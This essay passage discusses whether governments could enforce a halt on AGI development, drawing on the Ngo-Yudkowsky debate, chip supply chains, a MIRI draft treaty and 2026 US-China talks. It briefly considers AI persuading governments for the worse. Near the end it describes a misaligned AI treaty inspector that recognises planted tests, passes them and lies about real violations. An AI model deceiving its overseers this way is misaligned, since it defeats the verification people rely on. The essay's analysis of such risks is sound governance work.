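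This is awkward for anyone who hopes to use the middle range for a weak pivotal act. An AI that could change a great power's policy by persuasion alone could also change it for the worse, so people would need some reason to trust it other than its weakness.

### Showing the danger

Demonstrations that others can repeat avoid much of this problem. In *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer*, the alignment researcher Paul Christiano (2022) included "convincingly demonstrating the risk" among the ways aligned AI could make the world safer. He also included speeding up alignment research and using up opportunities that a misaligned AI would otherwise exploit to grow. He thought none of these had to be decisive by itself, a view close to Critch's in *Pivotal outcomes and pivotal processes*.

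Christiano was writing about aligned AI, so he didn't show that a weak, possibly misaligned AI would be enough. But he also argued that checking research is usually much easier than producing it, and that people can study AI deception before it becomes catastrophic. If he's right, an AI that helps with such a demonstration doesn't need to be fully aligned, as long as humans repeat the work.

Ngo agreed with Yudkowsky that there might be no consensus about the danger until AI posed a serious risk every year, and that the world might then react totally unproductively. In 2019 he had thought humanity had about an even chance of rising to such a challenge, and the COVID-19 pandemic made him less confident. He still thought ordinary influence on policy was more promising than a laboratory seizing overwhelming power, which governments would correctly see as a threat to their existence.

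How much a demonstration achieves depends on what leaders doubt. *AI Regulation May Be More Important Than AI Alignment For Existential Safety* (2023) argued for global regulation of hardware and data, and its readers disagreed about what stood in the way of a ban. One said that the biggest barrier was doubt about how likely AI is to be misaligned, and that research demonstrating a high risk might therefore be the most powerful tool available. Another replied that people readily believe AI could be misaligned but find it hard to believe that it will soon be powerful enough to take over the world.

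If the second reader is right, evidence of ability matters more than evidence of bad motives, so an AI that beats champion debaters or proves a famous conjecture may do a lot to persuade governments. But the first reader pointed out that visible progress strengthens both the fear of disaster and the wish to get AI first. A demonstration of deception doesn't promote the technology in the same way, so it is probably the better one to show a government already worried about falling behind.

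Leaders have also seen a danger before and done little about it. Critch had hoped that laboratories could win support for regulation by showing influential outsiders what their systems could do. One reader asked why this would work for AI when it hadn't worked for gain-of-function research, which makes viruses more infectious or more deadly. Researchers had demonstrated frightening results and people had proposed rules, but the world had not banned the research.

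### Has opinion turned against AI?

In September 2021 Ngo wrote that the case for alignment would become much stronger as people discovered more compelling examples of misalignment. He had no firm view on how compelling the worst examples before a catastrophe would be. He thought finding and publicising such examples would be particularly effective advocacy, and that people should prepare for it. He also expected problems in general to become easier to understand and solve as they came closer, and saw this as a key reason so many past predictions of doom had failed.

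Yudkowsky commented on the same document that countries with profitable chip industries would be very reluctant to sign a ban without "some vast shift in world popular and elite opinion against AI", which he said was not going to happen. By the end of the document, Ngo was less hopeful about governments than he had been at the start of the debate, even after allowing for better evidence.

In the US, at least, most people are now uneasy about AI. *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (AP-NORC, October 2026) reported that 64% of US adults held that opinion, including majorities of both parties, and that only 8% thought development was too slow. *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive about AI* (Our World in Data, November 2026) cited a September Quinnipiac poll in which 73% of respondents were somewhat or very concerned that future AI could threaten human survival.

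These figures count against Yudkowsky's forecast about the American public, but they don't refute the whole forecast, which also covered elites and the rest of the world. They don't confirm Ngo's explanation either, because people may think AI is moving too fast out of fear for their jobs, without having heard of any examples of misalignment. And people who are "somewhat concerned" about human survival may still vote on other issues.

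Leaders had not taken up the public's concern by 2025. Opinio Juris' *The Global Risk in Trump's AI Action Plan* (2025), a critical article on an international law blog, describes a US plan that treated deregulation as necessary for innovation and promoted exports of American AI. The plan is older than the polls, so it can't show how politicians will react to them. But competition between the US and China might make public concern insufficient, because a president who fully accepts the danger may still refuse to stop if the other country might continue. China responded to the plan by calling for more cooperation, and the article saw even this as reflecting both countries' sense that they were competing.

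## Could governments enforce a halt, and what would AI add?

A leader who wants to halt AGI also has to make other countries stop. In the written case he sent Yudkowsky on 25 September 2021, Ngo tried to estimate how hard this would be. For each measure that might reduce the risk, he asked how seriously key decision-makers would have to take the danger, and how powerful and competent they would have to be, for the measure to make a real difference. He combined the answers into one rough quantity, the "amount of competent power applied", and ranked some past efforts by it, focusing on the US contribution to each.

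| Past effort, smallest first | Ngo's notes | What he thought would take about as much |
|---|---|---|
| Banning chemical and biological weapons | – | The US and China keeping every other country from becoming a leader in AI |
| COVID-19 | mRNA vaccines, lockdowns, mask mandates | – |
| Nuclear non-proliferation | – | – |
| International Space Station | Cost the US about $75 billion | – |
| Climate change | Cost the US over $154 billion, "not very effectively" | The US and China enforcing a ban on AI above a certain level of autonomy |
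| Project Apollo | $156 billion in 2019 dollars; 400,000 workers at its peak | A good-faith joint US-China AGI project |
| First World War | – | – |
| Second World War | – | – |

Ngo called his three placements "wild speculations", since he had only just come up with the scale. He was more hopeful about a joint project after reading that President Kennedy had offered the Soviet Union a joint Moon mission, and that Khrushchev had reportedly come close to accepting. He wasn't sure how reliable the story was.

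Yudkowsky thought it "wholly false" that keeping other countries out of the lead would be as easy as banning chemical weapons. He thought it would take an effort closer to that of the First World War, with credible threats of military action against former allies. Other countries would have to give up profitable chip factories and computing clusters, perhaps while the US and China continued to advance. People found chemical weapons awful, and nobody was making a fortune from the equipment that could produce them. He compared an AI ban to banning advanced metal-forging so that nobody could overtake the US and China in making airplanes.

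He also found it strange that Ngo ranked a joint project as the hardest of the three, since the US and China could agree to one without forcing anything on anyone else. He thought coordination gets harder when more countries have to take part, when they have to take part more fully, and when they are less willing. But a joint project would require each country to share its most valuable technology with its main rival, which may be harder than working together against everyone else.

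Yudkowsky thought that only an effort on the scale of the Second World War would start to delay AGI significantly, and that the world would end before governments did anything close to that. Ngo expected governments to put about as much competent effort into AI risk as into COVID-19, and plausibly, though not probably, as much as into climate change. On his scale, an effort like the one on COVID-19 would be enough to keep other countries from taking the lead, but not to ban autonomous AI. He concluded that he had started the debate too optimistic about governance. He also found Yudkowsky's arguments about consequentialism less convincing than he had expected, but overall he came away thinking the risk from AI was higher.

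### A single supply chain

Carl Shulman, another researcher who commented on Ngo's document, agreed that an AI ban would be "much, much harder" than the ban on chemical weapons, which are of little military use. But he rejected the comparison with metal-forging, which is cheap and exists all over the world. The most advanced chips come from a single global supply chain that depends on ASML, a Dutch company whose machines print the finest circuits. By controlling this chain, a few governments could restrict AGI if it requires a great deal of computing power, but not if it requires very little.

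This partly changed Yudkowsky's mind. On 4 October he wrote that a lock on AI chips might take only the level of cooperation seen in the First World War, rather than the Second. He still worried that other countries would copy the supply chain, even if only with slightly older technology. Stopping them might mean firing cruise missiles at any new factory, which would raise the effort back to the level of the Second World War.

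Shulman and Yudkowsky estimated how long a lock could last by imagining that aliens had seized ASML and its suppliers. Shulman guessed that the rest of the world would fail to replace them in 2 years but succeed in 10, and Yudkowsky thought this sounded reasonable. Each of ASML's best machines has over 100,000 parts. China had spent tens of billions of dollars trying to build its own supply chain, but had captured only some of the market for older chips. Shulman thought a trillion dollars would give China a much better chance.

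Five years later, China still seems to be behind. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that China was ordering few of the advanced Nvidia chips it could buy under licence because it was trying to build its own, and he thought it was "probably many years behind" (Reuters, 2026, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*). Bessent has an interest in saying that American export controls work, but his estimate is consistent with Shulman's guess. Control of the supply chain may therefore give governments years, though probably not decades.

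### Nuclear and biological weapons

Ngo and Yudkowsky returned to arms control in a later conversation, published in February 2022. Ngo argued that people find better ways to control a technology once they know how it works. It would have been hard to plan nuclear arms control before anyone knew about uranium enrichment. Similarly, few people had considered limiting computing power before they saw from modern machine learning how much AI depends on it.

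Yudkowsky replied that countries had also learned specific things about biological weapons and written treaties to control them, and the treaties had failed. Shulman blamed the lack of verification, meaning checks that the parties are complying. The great powers hadn't cared enough about biological weapons to include any. After agreeing to the ban, the Soviet Union built the largest biological weapons program in history, and the US couldn't be sure it was doing so. The nuclear and chemical treaties did include verification, and Shulman thought it had worked.

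He suggested that the AI equivalent of the biological weapons ban would be a "nice unenforced statement of AI safety principles" that everyone would sign before going on to build AGI dangerously. Yudkowsky found this "INCREDIBLY PLAUSIBLE".

Ngo pointed out that a pessimist in the 1930s would have expected people to build nuclear bombs in their back yards within a few decades. Yudkowsky agreed that the history of nuclear weapons had gone surprisingly well, but he thought there were particular reasons for this. Not every country could mine uranium, centrifuges were hard to build, the great powers didn't want the weapons to spread, and nobody had an incentive to start a global nuclear war.

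Yudkowsky said he would be much more cheerful about AGI if making it more powerful brought no extra wealth, if it depended only on hardware, and if everyone knew exactly where the danger began. He compared it to a bomb that produces a stream of gold until somebody turns it up too far and ignites the atmosphere. Ngo objected that nuclear power produces wealth too. Yudkowsky later answered that nuclear plants are like narrow AI. People can get richer by building more of them, but a plant has no dial that can be turned up for more and more wealth until it destroys the world.

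Even if inspectors could verify perfectly that a country is obeying a limit, they couldn't tell whether the limit is low enough, because the threshold is unknown. Governments would need a wide safety margin, and a wider margin means giving up more profit.

### How long would a hardware cap last?

Better software also weakens any limit on hardware, because developers can train an equally capable AI with fewer chips. Ngo cited an OpenAI analysis in which the computing power needed for a fixed level of performance fell 44-fold over seven years. At this rate, a training run that needs 44,000 chips today would need 1,000 after seven years and about 23 after 14.

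That figure describes image-recognition systems between 2012 and 2019. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues cite a 2024 estimate that the computing power needed for a given capability falls threefold every year. At that rate, the same run would need about 20 chips after 7 years and a single chip in less than 10. AI that can do AI research could make progress even faster.

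Progress can also come in jumps. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the transformer, the design behind today's language models, by itself cut the required computing power 7.2-fold, about as much as two years of ordinary progress. Yudkowsky accepted that great powers could keep AGI locked up even if the required computing power fell 44-fold over seven years, provided AGI were otherwise like nuclear weapons. But he expected another change as large as the rise of deep learning, after which those powers would have to control individual GPUs. Ngo doubted that such a change would come, because neural networks seemed to him to have improved fairly continuously for decades.

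Either way, a cap on hardware runs out unless governments keep lowering it or also slow down research on software.

### A draft treaty

Aaron Scher, David Abecassis, Peter Barnett and Brian Abeyta, who work on technical governance at MIRI, propose doing both. They released their draft treaty in November 2025 and presented it in 2026 at the conference of the International Association for Safe and Ethical AI. The treaty is meant to prevent anyone from building artificial superintelligence, AI substantially smarter than humans at all cognitive tasks, until people can build it safely. They also want AI development to stop before anyone builds an AGI that could automate AI research.

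The treaty limits the total number of arithmetic operations that developers may use to train an AI:

- above 10²⁴ operations, training is illegal
- between 10²² and 10²⁴, developers need approval and monitoring
- below 10²², they can train freely

These limits are strict. DeepSeek-R1 and gpt-oss-120B, two models from 2025, each took about four or five times the upper limit to train. People could keep using existing models but couldn't train new ones on that scale.

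To verify the limits, intelligence agencies and police would first locate existing AI chips, using supply records, power consumption, whistleblowers and surprise inspections. Governments would track new chips from the factory. Anyone with more computing power than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025, would have to keep their chips in a monitored facility. Inspectors would have physical access to these facilities, at least until engineers develop reliable monitoring devices for the chips.

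If software kept improving threefold a year, the 44,000-chip run in the example would fit on 16 chips after a little more than seven years, and nobody would be monitoring it. Scher and colleagues therefore also want to ban research that leads towards superintelligence. They estimate that only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills to contribute to such research, so governments could check on them through interviews, whistleblowers and intelligence work. Inspectors would also look for unfamiliar algorithms in the training runs the treaty permits, as evidence of banned research.

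This is probably the hardest part of the treaty to enforce. Ideas are easier to hide than data centers, and a list of human researchers is less useful if AI can do the research. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that once such AI exists, governments would have to control its use as well as its training, which would require more invasive inspections.

The US and China would lead the coalition and could pressure other countries through diplomacy, sanctions and, if necessary, stronger measures. If the US paused alone, the nearest Chinese company might catch up in about six months, and even a joint pause might last only a couple of years before someone else caught up, so the treaty has to cover the whole world. This brings back Yudkowsky's worry about threatening allies, although Scher and colleagues expect most countries to join once they understand the danger. They believe the treaty would work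 technically if governments adopted it now, but say the political will doesn't exist.

### What would AI add?

Yudkowsky told Ngo that the AI "isn't doing much work here" in Ngo's plan to monitor AGI projects. The draft treaty mostly supports this remark, since it relies on inspectors, informants and chip records. So does "Plan A" in AI Futures Project's *Early US policy priorities for AGI*. Under that plan, a US-China agreement to slow development would depend on tracking chips, building monitoring devices into them and keeping an international registry.

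Ngo suggested that AI could make monitoring good enough for rivals to trust each other. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) lists sources of evidence that could reveal hidden projects, including satellite and infrared images, suppliers' records, whistleblowers and inspections of suspicious sites. An AI could search the images and records much faster than human analysts and tell inspectors where to look. But a data center that is underwater or otherwise well hidden would be hard to find with these methods, and an AI can't analyse evidence that nobody has collected. A government that refuses to let inspectors in is a bigger obstacle than a shortage of analysts.

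AI could do more about one reason for such a refusal, which is that governments don't want foreign inspectors to learn their military and commercial secrets. A human inspector can't forget what they have seen. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) raises the possibility of using AI to review sensitive information without revealing it. For example, two governments could agree on an AI inspector and run it on a sealed computer inside a data center. The AI would read the code and training records, report only whether the data center complied with the treaty, and then be deleted.

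This is the most promising version of Ngo's proposal, because the AI would contribute substantially and might not have to be smarter than a good human auditor. The difficulty is that each government would have to trust that the other hadn't tampered with the inspector, and both would need to know that it wasn't deceiving them. They could test it by planting violations for it to find, but a misaligned AI that recognised the tests could pass them and still lie about a real violation. According to the same paper, AI must become both more capable and safer before this kind of verification is possible, and simpler methods are likely to be critical if governments need an agreement soon.

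It also mentions training AI systems to follow international agreements. A laboratory that relied on such systems would find it harder to cheat. A government planning to cheat could train its own AI without this restriction, but only in secret.

AI can also help write a treaty. Scher and colleagues used language models for background research and to help draft and refine their text, though people wrote the vast majority of it. Negotiators could ask an AI to play a government that wants to cheat, and close the loopholes it finds. This would improve the treaty, but better wording won't help much until governments want an agreement. They already have a detailed draft and aren't negotiating over it.

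### Yudkowsky's campaign for a ban

In 2021 Yudkowsky asked people not to try monitoring AGI projects yet, because it would backfire. In March 2023 he called in a *Time* essay for an indefinite worldwide moratorium on large training runs, with no exceptions for governments or militaries. He wanted governments to track every GPU sold, to cap the computing power used for training and lower the cap as algorithms improved, and to be willing to destroy a rogue data center by airstrike. In their 2025 book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, he and Soares argued for a ban on the grounds that superintelligence built with anything like current techniques and understanding would lead to human extinction.

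Yudkowsky's main reason in the essay was that making superhuman AI safe could take decades, and people would not get a second chance if they failed. He also had some hope, because friends had told him that when people outside the AI industry first hear about the risk of extinction, they often say maybe nobody should build AGI. He found this saner than what he had heard from the industry for 20 years.

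His view of what a halt would require doesn't seem to have changed much. In 2021 he already thought that an effort on the scale of a world war could delay AGI, and *AGI Ruin* allowed that a complete halt to progress in hardware and software would prevent the disaster. But he now asks governments to do it. His plan doesn't need a weak AI, so it is consistent with his claim that no weak pivotal act exists.

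It fits less well with his reply to Ngo about persuasion. If a book has a real chance of convincing governments to halt AGI, then an argument can be compelling enough to do that without being superhuman manipulation. Yudkowsky could answer that the chance is small but every alternative is worse.

### Talks between the US and China

Governments began to discuss the subject in 2026. In September, Atlantic Council's *Don’t count on Trump and Xi to slow down AI* (2026) reported that fears of a catastrophe had put AI at the top of the agenda for the next meeting between Donald Trump and Xi Jinping. When Xi visited the US later that month, the two countries agreed to hold a dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and to set up a channel for communicating about AI incidents, according to Xinhua's *Urgent* (2026). The White House called the dialogue the "Super Intelligence Dialogue", according to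 Berkowitz's *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026). By 11 November, Bessent had said it had started, according to Sputnik's *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026).

Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen that month. Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026) reported that Trump warned regulation could hamper innovation, while Xi wanted AI to remain under human control. Bessent told CNBC the next day that the two leaders had agreed that no major military operation should begin without human involvement. He added that American labs needed to keep their technological lead. A week later, neither government had explained how the military agreement would work, according to *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026).

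So far this is closer to Shulman's unenforced statement of principles than to MIRI's treaty. The military agreement restricts how the two countries use AI, but not how capable they make it. An AI inspector also would not address Trump's objection, which was about innovation rather than Chinese cheating.
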